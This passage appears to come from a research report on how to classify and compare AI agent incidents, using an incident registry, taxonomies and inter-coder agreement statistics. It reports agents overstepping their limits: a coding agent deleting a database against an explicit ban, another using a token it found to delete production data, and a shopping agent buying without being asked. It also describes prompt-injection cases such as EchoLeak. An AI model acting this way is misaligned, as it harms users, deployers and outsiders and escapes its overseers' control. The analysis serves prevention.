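Kumar and colleagues base their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. The records are disclosures rather than a sample of agents in use, so the 24% does not estimate how likely an agent is to do harm. Most come from people who look for vulnerabilities and publish them before anyone suffers a loss. If those researchers published twice as much, the percentage would fall even if no agent became safer. One research site, embracethered.com, was the first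 source for 75 of the records. Excluding those records raises the share with realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry's figures on autonomy show why the separate fields are useful. Realized harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These differences largely reflect the mix of disclosures at each level. Attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, which usually involve harm at any level of autonomy, make up 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records but only seven of the 83 assistant records. When the researchers recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of disclosures, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but these records cannot show that it does.

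### Ninety-two failures without an attacker

The 92 failures without an adversary include destructive commands, unrequested publication and loss of control in physical machines. Kumar and colleagues compare them with InjecAgent, a test suite for agents that pairs 62 attacks with 17 tools a user might ask an agent to use, making 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the test is whether the agent follows it. The cases correspond to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

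An agent could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a database during a code freeze. Of the seven test cases, only EchoLeak resembles what InjecAgent tests. InjecAgent is meant to test prompt injection, so a good score should not be treated as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, permissions, state and recovery options in tests that contain no attacker's text. A tester could imitate the Replit failure by forbidding changes and then making the database appear empty, and the OpenClaw failure by using an inbox large enough to trigger context compaction.

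An engineer looking for precedents for a failure like Replit's or Operator's would start with only 38 of the 92 failures, those that are among the 336 records of generative systems acting as agents. Of those 38, 34 involved realized harm. Another 44 of the 92 involve other kinds of system, nearly all of them physical machines, and in the remaining ten the agent was not the one that acted.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The paper lists that employer as Anaconda, while Enkrypt AI runs the registry and classifies its records with a further taxonomy of its own, according to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*. A security vendor benefits if customers believe that attacks are common and that existing tests leave gaps. Kumar and colleagues do not encourage the first belief, since they decline to estimate failure rates or rank vendors. The InjecAgent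 comparison does support the second, and they are already using the registry to generate scenarios for their own method of testing agents. The comparison is easy to check, because every InjecAgent case has an attacker by design. The commercial interest matters more in their choices of which events to include and how to code them, which are harder to check.

### The seven cases in four schemes

The table places the test cases in the schemes that cover most of them. An asterisk marks a placement that the scheme's makers published. The other entries apply the published definitions, and another coder might disagree with some of them. For Wang and colleagues, the asterisked entries are the modes that each case illustrates in their paper, but a case may also have other modes.

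| Case | Wang and colleagues | OWASP risk | Microsoft failure mode | Registry: trigger and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Insufficient control* | Rogue agents* | Excessive agency, loosely | No attacker; realized* |
| PocketOS | No timely intervention* | Privilege abuse; perhaps rogue agents | Excessive agency | No attacker; realized |
| Kiro | Overextension of delegated authority* | Privilege abuse; perhaps tool misuse | Excessive agency | No attacker; realized |
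| OpenClaw | Intervention or handoff failure* | Rogue agents | No close match | No attacker; realized |
| Telecom bot | Intervention or handoff failure* | Outside scope if it followed fixed rules | No close match | Outside the registry's period |
| EchoLeak | Excluded, since no harm is documented | Agent goal hijack* | Cross-domain prompt injection | Attacker; demonstrated* |
| Operator | Boundary violation* | Rogue agents or tool misuse | Misinterpretation or excessive agency | No attacker; realized |

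The Replit and PocketOS incidents had identical MIT labels in the AI Incident Database. OWASP's list can separate them because only PocketOS involved a credential created for another purpose. PocketOS and Kiro can both be classified under OWASP's privilege abuse category, but it doesn't distinguish a token the agent found from permissions it inherited. Microsoft's "excessive agency" category covers all three incidents, even though they needed different fixes.

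The examples in Wang and colleagues put Replit, PocketOS and Kiro in three different modes, but coding every mode that applies to each incident might show overlap. Their definition of overextended authority covers permission given for one purpose that later extends to other activities. Crane's token for managing web domains fits this at least as well as Kiro's inherited access. PocketOS might also share "insufficient control" with Replit, because both agents broke a rule they had been given. Searching only by each incident's most prominent mode would miss both connections.

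Of the four schemes, only the one by Wang and colleagues has a category for failed attempts to regain control, so only it groups OpenClaw with the telecom bot, which they date to 2018. The shared code correctly describes what the people responsible experienced, but not why the attempts failed. Wang and colleagues also call OpenClaw's deletion of more than 200 emails irreversible, which the other accounts do not. If they are right, the case should also have the code "no effective repair".

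The registry's trigger and outcome fields put five of the seven cases in one group and separate EchoLeak from them. This grouping is useful for someone assembling tests that involve no attacker, but it is too coarse for diagnosis. The outcome field also doesn't distinguish Lemkin's temporary loss from a permanent one, since both count as realized.

### One category or several fields

If each incident gets a single category, an editor can classify it quickly, the counts add up to the number of incidents, and readers can understand a chart without learning how the fields combine. This is often enough for a regulator tracking broad kinds of harm. But a coder who must choose one part of a failure leaves out the others, as with Kiro under CSET's six mechanisms. Two careful coders could agree on every fact of that case and still put it in different categories.

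OWASP's list and Wang and colleagues' modes avoid the forced choice by allowing several codes. But the absence of a code such as "no effective repair" is as ambiguous as a blank on the OECD's form. A separate recovery field can include "unknown", so that a search for unrecovered losses does not assume a loss was recovered when nothing was recorded.

Separate fields have drawbacks too. They take longer to fill in, and filtering by several at once soon leaves very few records. Of the registry's 336 core records, only two involve an approval-gated agent in either an attack in the wild or a failure without an adversary. An investigator can read both, but two records are too few for a statistical comparison.

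A field can also be worth keeping even when another field mostly predicts it. In the registry, guessing whether harm occurred from how the event became public would be wrong for only 28 of 487 records. Those 28 include a research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. A single "research demonstration" category would not distinguish that event from a harmless laboratory test.

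For agent incidents, it makes sense to keep one broad harm category for counting and separate fields for the trigger, the agent's authority, its action and what people could do about it. The registry already handles OWASP's risks in a similar way, with one main code per record followed by any others that apply. The software fault should also have its own field, though for most public incidents it would remain unknown until someone with the logs explained what happened. A search for excessive permissions would then find both the PocketOS and Kiro incidents, and a further field for how the agent got its access would tell them apart.

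## Criteria for comparing two agent incidents

Separate fields are only useful if different coders fill them in the same way, so each field needs a question, a fixed set of answers and a rule for doubtful cases. The fields for autonomy and realized harm, and the rules for recognising two reports of one event, come from Kumar and colleagues. The distinctions between kinds of failed checkpoint and failed stop come from Wang and colleagues. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the task and how the agent got access to each tool. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines classes of reversibility. The remaining fields and most of the decision rules are a new synthesis, which nobody has yet tested on a large collection of incidents.

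| Criterion | Question | Allowed values | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What set the failure off? | Attacker's input; fault in the environment; ordinary request | Simplified from Kumar and colleagues |
| Task | What had the user asked for? | A report or suggestion; a named change; a goal with the means left open | Ezell and colleagues; values new |
| Authority by instruction | Had anyone told the agent whether it could do this? | Requested; not addressed; forbidden | New |
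| Authority by access | Did its access exceed the task, and where did it come from? | Matched or wider; given, inherited or found | Ezell and colleagues in part |
| Action | What did the harmful step do? | Read; write; delete; pay; publish; send | New |
| Unintended tool use | How did the step depart from the request? | Wrong tool; wrong arguments; beyond the request; turned by an attacker; no departure | New, from several error taxonomies |
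| Autonomy | How independently was the agent acting when it failed? | Assistant; approval-gated; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous | Kumar and colleagues |
| Checkpoint | What happened to the approval step? | Absent; skipped; inherited; approved | Wang and colleagues |
| Chance to stop | Could a person have halted the action? | No chance; chance not used; tried and failed; stopped | Wang and colleagues |
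| Reversibility | Who could undo the effect, and at what cost? | No effect; restorable; compensable; hard to recover; irreversible | Waghmare and Sufi |
| Bearer of harm | Who suffered the harm? | User; deployer; outsider | Wang and colleagues; values new |
| Outcome | Did a real party suffer it? | Realized; demonstrated | Kumar and colleagues |

Every field also allows "unknown". Coders will need that value often, because Kumar and colleagues found that public sources contain too little information about authority and reversibility to analyse them.

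### Trigger, task and authority

Coders check the three triggers in order and stop at the first that fits. An attacker's input therefore takes priority even when a user's ordinary question started the run, as in EchoLeak. A fault in the environment means that something outside the agent was not as the task assumed, such as the credential mismatch at PocketOS. OpenClaw is a borderline case because context compaction apparently removed Summer Yue's instruction. Compaction is part of the agent's scaffolding, so coders record the trigger as an ordinary request and enter the compaction in the field for software faults. Using only three values loses some detail, but Kumar and colleagues use eight and still put 113 of their 487 records under "other".

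Coders classify the task by the user's latest words before the failure, not by the agent's interpretation of them. Geoffrey Fowler first asked the agent to find cheap eggs, which was a request for a report. He later allowed it to add eggs to the basket, which made the task a named change, but that change did not include paying.

Authority needs separate fields for instructions and permissions because they work differently. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others and can disregard. A permission sets what the agent can do regardless of its instructions.

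An action counts as forbidden only if the wording of an instruction covers it. The standing rule at PocketOS concerned destructive git commands, so the agent's deletion of a storage volume counts as "not addressed". This reads the rule strictly even though its purpose was plain, because coders can check wording but are likely to disagree about purpose.

For access, coders ask what access the task required, whether the agent had more than that, and how the agent got its access. Ezell and colleagues list several sources: the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, an account the agent created, or a tool that required no credentials. Their list has no category for a password the agent came across in a file, so this scheme adds "found". PocketOS is the borderline case here too. Accounts of the incident conflict, but the two detailed ones agree that the agent found its token, so "found"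 is the better code.

### The type of action

Coders classify the harmful step by its effect, regardless of the command's name. In EchoLeak, loading an image looked like reading, but the image's address carried confidential data to an attacker, so the correct code is "send".

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under different approval rules. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that distinguished only reads from writes would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated fetching a web page as a possible way of exposing data would have paused all 29. The extra 11 depend entirely on how the researchers modelled web access, and all the runs used the same AI model, so the result doesn't measure how well such a rule would protect anyone. It does show that someone classifying an incident can miss the harmful step if they assume that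 an action labelled "read" is harmless.

When one decision involves two actions, coders record the one that did the harm, so they code Kiro's plan to "delete and recreate" an environment as a deletion. "Send" covers messages, data and orders to people, so coders also use it for the telecom bot that dispatched technicians.

### Four kinds of unintended tool use

Unintended tool use is a tool call that took effect and did something the person who set the task did not want. This definition excludes calls that fail, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, because a call that never runs rarely harms anyone by itself. Failed calls still matter to developers, and *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how well models correct their own errors, has separate categories for invented tools and for faults such as timeouts.

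Most published taxonomies of tool errors are a poor fit for incidents because they focus on whether the agent made the call correctly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports seven error types from one such taxonomy, ToolScan, including missing and repeated calls, invented function names, wrong argument values and badly formatted output. An agent can delete a production database without making any of these errors. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers the use of tools beyond their intended scope, but groups it with poor choices of tool under "tool selection error". *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) divides the problem more usefully into choosing the wrong tool, passing unsafe arguments, trusting malicious output and combining plausible calls into an unsafe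 sequence. It still has no category for a single, correct call that goes further than the user asked.

The following questions separate four kinds. Coders take them in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Did an outsider's text or a tampered component determine the tool or its arguments? If so, an attacker turned the tool.
2. Did the user want no action of this kind, through any tool? Then the agent used a permitted tool beyond the request.
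3. Did the user want the action, but through a different tool? Then it was the wrong tool.
4. Did the user want the action through this tool, but with a different target, amount or time? Then it was the right tool with the wrong arguments.

The order adapts a rule from *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents. Its grader checks for prohibited tools first and gives wrong parameters a separate label.

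Shopping for eggs can illustrate all four kinds of failure. Operator bought eggs when Fowler had asked it only to find them, so it exceeded his request. If he had asked for a dozen and received twelve dozen, the arguments would have been wrong. If he had named one grocery service and Operator had ordered through another, it would have used the wrong tool. If hidden text on a web page had made Operator send his money to a stranger's shop, an attacker would have controlled how it used the tool.

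Here, a call is "permitted" if the agent's access allowed it. The access field records whether anyone meant the agent to have that access. Without this rule, the PocketOS incident would fit none of the four kinds, because Railway's interface accepted the token but nobody had given it to the agent for that purpose.

Open-ended tasks need another rule, because a user who asks for a repair leaves the method to the agent. A method goes beyond the request if it destroys, spends or discloses something the request did not mention. According to public accounts, Kiro's deletion went beyond the request, but it would not have if an engineer had discussed rebuilding the environment beforehand.

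One run can contain several errors, and one may lead to the next. *ToolCritic* (2025), a system for correcting tool errors in conversations, identifies only the primary error. Coders can classify an incident by the earliest error without which the harm would not have happened. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only staging, which would be an error about the target. But it had already chosen a deletion that nobody wanted, so the incident is classified as "beyond the request". If Crane had asked it to clear the staging volume, the same command would be classified as "wrong arguments".

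An incomplete user request can also lead to wrong arguments. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a study in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail when they could have asked for it. Coders should therefore record both what the user left out and what the agent filled in.

### Autonomy, checkpoints and stopping

Like Kumar and colleagues, Wang and colleagues code autonomy by the role people actually held at the moment of failure. An assistant responds within a user's request, while a semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps within a delegated task. The highest level covers systems such as the Remoteli bot, which chose and published posts in a continuous loop without human approval. Kumar and colleagues reserve "approval-gated" for cases where a consequential action passes through an explicit confirmation. Operator is therefore classified as semi-autonomous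 for the egg purchase, regardless of what its maker had promised.

A checkpoint is absent if nobody had required approval for the action. Wang and colleagues give the example of an outsider who persuaded a financial services firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval. A checkpoint is skipped if approval was required but the action went ahead without it. It is inherited if the agent was let through because of a person's standing, and approved if a person said yes, whether or not they reviewed the action properly.

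OpenClaw and Operator both skipped a checkpoint, so the two incidents should have the same main code. Each record should also note where the requirement was, because the fixes differ. Yue needed something outside the conversation to enforce her rule. OpenAI already had a confirmation step and needed to find out why it had not appeared.

When judging whether anyone had a chance to stop the agent, coders consider only people who were watching or whom the system had alerted. Fowler had walked away from his computer, so the Operator incident is coded "no chance". Calling this an unused chance would be unfair, because people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch them.

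Coders should also record how a person stopped the system. In the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, people who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction. A German man could not silence his Alexa speaker from his phone, and the music ended when police entered his flat and unplugged it. Yue also tried to stop the system by message, and when that failed she stopped it at the computer. A record marked only "stopped" would omit that the first control she tried had failed.

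### Reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides agents' actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those whose effects can be compensated for at a cost, and those that are irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is deleting unique data without a backup. If there were a backup, the same command would belong in another class, so the name of a tool is not enough to classify an action.

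The route an agent takes to an action also matters, because it can affect how easily the damage can be undone. The PocketOS volume would have been easy to recover if the agent had deleted it through Railway's dashboard, which delays deletion by 48 hours.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete copy of the earlier state must exist, a given party must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. When they assess tools in advance, that party is whoever acts through the tool. For a past incident, the user or deployer makes more sense, since they have to repair the damage.

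| Class | What recovery requires | Example of a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | The agent only previews the deletion |
| Restorable | The user or deployer can restore the exact earlier state | Jason Lemkin rolls back his Replit database |
| Compensable | A known step gives an acceptable substitute at a limited cost | A developer rebuilds a deleted search index from the original files |
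| Hard to recover | Someone else must act, or the effort has no known limit | Railway restores PocketOS's data from its own disaster backups |
| Irreversible | Nothing can restore the loss or make it good | No copy exists anywhere |

One incident can have effects in more than one class. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers had already spent a Saturday serving drivers without booking records, and that could not be undone. Coders should classify each effect separately and use the highest class when they need a single value, as Waghmare and Sufi do for a tool with several effects.

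Time can also change the class. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks risky tool calls, checks a time-limited undo against the state that the action would leave behind. It gives an exact inverse a weight *w* and a compensating action *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the part that the compensating action cannot undo. A time-limited undo gets *w* until the limit expires and zero afterwards. Similarly, an operator could cancel one of the telecom bot's visits until the technician had made the journey. Coders should therefore record the class that applied when somebody could first have acted, along with the time of recovery.

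Restoring an old copy can do further damage if people have worked on the data since. Waghmare and Sufi let a program edit a file, had a second party edit it afterwards, and then restored the original, which erased the second party's work in every trial. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. PocketOS faced a similar risk because Crane had put his customers back to work on a three-month-old backup before Railway recovered the newer data. Replacing the backup with the recovered data could have erased the bookings made in between.

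The five classes are harder to apply than they look. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change. Coders will probably do better if they judge the three conditions separately and derive the class from those judgments. They should not rely on the agent's own assessment, which was wrong in the Replit case.

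### Who bore the harm, and whether it was real

The three kinds of bearer are users, who gave the agent its task, deployers, who put it into operation, and outsiders, who did neither. Coders list every kind that applies. PocketOS was the deployer of a coding agent, and its paying customers are outsiders because they used its booking software but had nothing to do with the agent.

Outsiders matter because they usually cannot stop the agent or ask it to repair the damage. In one case from Wang and colleagues, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not. The member who lost the place had no connection with the agent or its user.

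When classifying outcomes, Kumar and colleagues count harm as realized only if a real party experienced the consequence. An experiment on a live product is a demonstration unless it affects someone. In one of their borderline cases, researchers studying exposed passwords and keys found 11,908 that still worked, and affected companies had to replace or cancel keys. The registry classifies this as realized harm, which is reasonable because the work was a real burden on the companies, even if no thief had used the keys.

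### The order of comparison

The first step in comparing incidents is to rule out pairs of reports that describe the same event. Two reports about the Replit deletion would agree in every field and rank at the top of any list of similar cases, but an investigator would learn nothing from the match. Kumar and colleagues searched for such pairs by checking for shared identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a person reviewed each pair. They count a campaign as one event however many malicious files it involves. They count a flaw and a later attack that exploits it as two events only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. Deletions on two developers' computers are separate events even if the same model caused both in the same week.

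Mechanism comes next and covers every field from the trigger to the chance to stop. Consequence comes last and covers reversibility, the bearer of the harm and the outcome. If consequence came before mechanism, the damage would dominate the comparison, which is the main weakness of the general taxonomies. Reversibility could arguably go in either group, since a missing backup is also a fault that someone can fix. It belongs with consequence because a backup limits the loss from a deletion without preventing it.

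If a field's value is known for one incident and unknown for the other, the field is neither a match nor a mismatch. Two unknown values do not count as a match, because otherwise the most poorly documented incidents would look the most alike.

### Would one control have prevented both?

Two incidents can have matching fields but different causes, so a further test is to name one control that would have prevented both. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set a precedent in computer security by calling for separate identifiers for software flaws that can be fixed independently. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend putting a cause of an agent incident in whichever category best helps an investigator find a corrective action.

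The CVE rules are for deciding whether two reports concern the same flaw, so they need changes before they can be used to compare incidents. Under those rules, similar flaws in two products usually get separate identifiers unless the products share the faulty code. Incidents at two companies can match without shared code, as long as each company could have installed the same kind of control. The CVE rules also say that an organisation should assign one identifier when it can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently. If it is unclear whether one control would have worked in both incidents, the investigator should instead leave the result undetermined, because a false match could lead to the wrong repair.

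The test is most likely to mislead when the control is too broad. Removing all of an agent's access would have prevented nearly every incident, but also the agent's work. A control should count only if it would have left the agent able to do its task and it acts on a fault that both accounts establish.

Even then, some controls are so general that preventing both incidents in a pair is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Requiring a person's approval before any deletion or payment would have prevented the Replit, PocketOS, OpenClaw and Operator incidents, and perhaps Kiro's, if that person had read the request and refused. Limiting every credential to the operations it was issued for would have prevented the PocketOS deletion and probably Kiro's, but not the other five cases. Fowler's shop login, for instance, was meant for buying groceries. The credential limit is better evidence of a shared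 mechanism because it covers fewer cases. Anyone reporting the test result should name the control and say how many other cases in the collection it covers.

A description of a control is also uninformative if it only restates the failure. For example, "a stop that works" would have ended any incident in which a stop failed. The description has to include a mechanism, such as a switch that cuts the agent's connection to its tools without passing through the model.

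The test also cannot sort incidents into separate groups. Crane calls for confirmation of destructive operations, tokens with limited scope and backups stored elsewhere. Either of the first two could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and each links PocketOS to a different set of cases. Two incidents that both match PocketOS may therefore have nothing in common with each other.

### Verdicts on three pairs

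The table gives the codes that decide the three comparisons. "Probably" marks a value that the public accounts support but do not establish.

| Field | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro | OpenClaw | Telecom bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Probably an environment fault | Environment fault | Ordinary request | Ordinary request | Unknown |
| Instruction | Forbidden | Not addressed | Unknown | Forbidden | Unknown |
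| Access | Matched; given | Wider; found | Wider; inherited | Wider; given | Unknown |
| Tool use | Beyond the request | Beyond the request | Probably beyond the request | Beyond the request | Probably wrong arguments |
| Checkpoint | Skipped | Absent | Skipped or inherited | Skipped | Unknown |
| Chance to stop | No chance | No chance | Unknown | Failed by message; stopped at the computer | Tried and failed |
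| Reversibility | Restorable | Hard to recover | Service restored; lasting loss unknown | Unknown | Journeys irreversible |
| Bearer | User | Deployer and outsiders | Outsiders | User | Deployer |

The Replit and PocketOS incidents differ in mechanism. Both agents deleted a database that nobody had asked them to delete, and nobody could have intervened in time. But Replit's agent broke an explicit ban using access it needed for its work, whereas the PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file. Neither a narrower token nor a separate production database would have prevented both deletions. Enforced approval is the only control that covers both, but it also covers most of the other cases. The consequences also differ, because only Lemkin, the Replit user, could restore the data himself.

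PocketOS and Kiro are a probable mechanism match. In each case, a credential allowed more than the people responsible for it had realised, and the agent used it to delete something while trying to fix a problem. Credentials limited to their purpose would probably have prevented both incidents. The match is uncertain because Amazon has not said whether the engineer's intended role would also have allowed the deletion. If so, correcting the misconfiguration would not have prevented it, and the match would fail. The incidents also differ in how the agent got its access, so each has a fix that would not have helped in the other: keeping tokens out of files the agent can read for PocketOS, and giving the agent its own role instead of the engineer's for Amazon. An engineer investigating one of these incidents should still read about the other.

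Attempts to stop the agent failed in both the OpenClaw and telecom bot incidents, but whether the incidents share a mechanism is undetermined. They involved different kinds of unintended tool use. Yue's agent did something she had not requested, while the telecom bot's job apparently included sending technicians, and it sent them when it should not have. It is unknown why the bot's operators could not stop it. Their command may never have reached the bot, or the bot may have restarted the same job after each attempt. Yue stopped her agent with a switch outside it once she reached her computer, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the telecom team had tried such a switch and it failed. The similarity justifies asking the company for details, but it is a poor basis for choosing a fix.

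### Similar for what purpose?

How similar two incidents are depends on what someone wants to know, so there may be no single right verdict. An insurer that covers the cost of restoring data may reasonably group Replit with PocketOS, since both could lead to the same kind of claim. A regulator concerned with people who never agreed to use an agent may group PocketOS with Kiro and the gym's waiting list. An engineer would group PocketOS with Kiro because both involved excessive permissions.

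The purpose of a comparison determines which fields to compare and in what order, which is a good reason to store the fields separately instead of storing a single judgement of similarity. The values of the fields are the same for every reader. The PocketOS token, for example, came from an unrelated file whoever is reading the record. The order above, with mechanism before consequence, is for people trying to prevent a recurrence. An insurer could start with reversibility and the bearer of the harm, and a regulator with the bearer and the outcome. Any list of similar incidents should name the fields on which they match, so that a reader with a different purpose can tell whether the match is relevant.

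These twelve fields favour prevention. An insurer would also want the size of the loss and the contract that allocates it, and a regulator would want to know which law applied. Both can add fields without changing the others, but their purposes don't justify recording a false value. It would be wrong, for example, for an insurer to price the Replit deletion as a permanent loss, or for an engineer to study it as a case of a destroyed backup.

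## Coding the incidents: agreement, missing values and machine labels

Coding an incident means reading its sources and choosing one of the allowed values for each field. A coder using the twelve fields above would gather the sources, note the date of each, apply the decision rules and attach the passage that supports each value. A second coder would then do the same without seeing the first coder's answers. Both coders need the same sources. If only one of them had seen Jer Crane's later post about PocketOS's recovery, they would disagree about the loss for a reason unrelated to the field's definition.

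Coders should compare their answers before discussing them. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), annotators coded 547 GitHub issues about coding agents and took each disagreement to a meeting, where a third rater led the discussion until everyone agreed. This is a sensible way to reach final labels, but agreement reached in a meeting doesn't show how often two people would have agreed on their own.

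### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents to which both coders gave the same value. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders judge whether the harm in each of 100 incidents was reversible:

| | Second coder: irreversible | Second coder: reversible | Total |
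|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **First coder: irreversible** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First coder: reversible** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder answers "irreversible" 30% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "irreversible" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of incidents and both say "reversible" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

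kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a standard minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. The two coders in the example fall short of both minimums despite agreeing 80% of the time.

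The gap between the two measures grows when one answer is rare. In the same paper, three language models had high agreement on a label mainly because nearly every answer was "false", and their kappa was low. Irreversible harm could easily be this rare in a collection of incidents. If two coders each marked five of 100 incidents as irreversible but had only one in common, they would agree on 92% of the incidents with a kappa of 0.16, and would disagree on eight of the nine that either had marked.

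Coders can disagree without either making a mistake. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) attributes to McGregor the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. In the Kiro case, the sources conflict about the second approval, so two careful coders could enter different values for the checkpoint. They can't settle this by meeting, so the record should keep both values, each with its source.

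Coders can agree on a label that is wrong. Two coders who relied on early coverage of the Replit deletion might both wrongly record the data as permanently lost.

### Independent coding and review

Wang and colleagues measured agreement twice. Two of them first screened 50 candidate incidents independently, deciding whether each belonged in the study and, if not, why not. Their kappa was 0.85. Once the definitions of the 12 failure modes had settled, the same two independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection. They resolved disagreements by discussion and by rechecking the sources, then divided the other 556 incidents between them.

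Kappa for the modes ranged from 0.74 for accumulated behavioural drift to 0.93 for an unclear agent role. Agreement was also high for the modes closest to the fields for stopping and undoing an action. Kappa was 0.91 for both "no timely intervention" and "intervention or handoff failure", and 0.79 for "no effective repair". News reports evidently contain enough for two people to recognise that a stop failed, even when they do not explain why.

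The coders had spent more than sixteen rounds writing and revising the definitions together, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how well an editor with only the written codebook would do. For rare modes, one or two incidents can also move kappa from one band of the scale to another. "No effective repair" applies to 42 of the 695 incidents, so a sample of 139 would contain about eight. If each coder assigned the mode to eight incidents and they had six in common, kappa would be 0.73. With seven in common, it would be 0.87.

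Autonomy had the highest kappa, 0.95, partly because Wang and colleagues had cut it to two levels, the most that incident reports could support. Coarser categories usually raise agreement because coders have fewer boundaries to disagree about, but they also separate fewer incidents. The autonomy field proposed above has four levels, and nobody has published how well independent coders agree on them.

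Those four levels come from the Agent Incident Registry. One curator made or settled its initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figures because the second person could see the first one's labels. They are right not to, since a reviewer who sees "semi-autonomous" only has to find it acceptable, whereas an independent coder has to choose it over three alternatives. The OWASP codes also call for caution, because for 175 of the 451 records within that list's scope, every code comes from a rule applied to other fields, and an error in one of those fields can carry over into the codes.

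A full review can still catch omissions in every record, whereas Wang and colleagues double-coded only a fifth of theirs. A registry could combine a full review with double-coding of a sample. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a language model was the second reviewer for the full dataset, and a second human annotator, who saw neither the earlier labels nor the model's output, coded a sample of 280 items. The paper reports human–human and human–model agreement separately. The human–model kappa for the name of the failure was 0.72 for records from published literature, which the paper treats as auxiliary evidence.

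### Missing values are a result

Tool access is unknown for all 487 records in the registry. For 390 of them (80%), the sources do not state what happened to any control, for example whether a safeguard held or failed. Authority, reversibility and the size of financial losses are also recorded too rarely to analyse. These are among the fields investigators need most, and better definitions or more coders would not fill them.

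Kumar and colleagues treat a source's silence about a safeguard as "unknown" and never as evidence that there was none. To see why this matters, suppose that a safeguard failed in 60 of the 97 records that do state an outcome. (The 60 is invented for the example.) There are then three ways to report the result:

| Treatment of the 390 silent records | Share with a failed safeguard |
|---|---:|
| Count silence as "no failure" | 60 of 487, or 12% |
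| Leave the silent records out | 60 of 97, or 62% |
| Allow for either answer in each | 12% to 92% |

The first figure counts missing information as a good outcome. The second is valid only if the records with missing outcomes resemble the others, which is doubtful because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, sources seldom report controls that hold. Only the third requires no assumption, but it is too wide to be useful. The registry therefore leaves control outcomes out of its statistics.

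The test cases show the same problem on a small scale. Four involved a deletion. The data was recovered in two of them, and in the other two, Kiro and OpenClaw, it is unclear from the accounts whether anything was permanently lost. Coding the unclear cases as "no permanent loss" would give a count of zero out of four, although the true count could be anywhere from zero to two.

A default label can hide missing information. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to list the responses to 9,705 incident entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The model found a response in 6,902 entries, and the rest got the label "No mitigation taken". In a check of 100 articles, all 26 such labels were correct, but only in the sense that the article mentioned no response. Each entry rests on only the first article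 linked to it, and a company may repair the damage after that article appears. Popchanovska and colleagues call the label a model's judgement, not a confirmed fact. "No response reported" would have been a better label.

Unknown values can also inflate kappa. Suppose two coders both enter "unknown" for 80 of 100 incidents, and on the other 20 they agree about reversibility only half the time, as they would by chance. Observed agreement is 0.90 and kappa is about 0.71, which counts as substantial on the usual scale. This kappa reflects only their agreement about which incidents have evidence. A study should therefore report two agreement figures for each field, one for whether the sources establish a value and another for the value itself.

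When a label is disputed rather than missing, bounds can show how much the dispute matters. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person acted on. As coded, the agent acted in 380 records, and 124 of those (33%) involved realized harm. Without the disputed records, the share is 100 of 315 (32%). Counting disputed records as agent actions only when no harm was realized gives a lower bound of 27%, and counting them only when harm was realized gives an upper bound of 42%.

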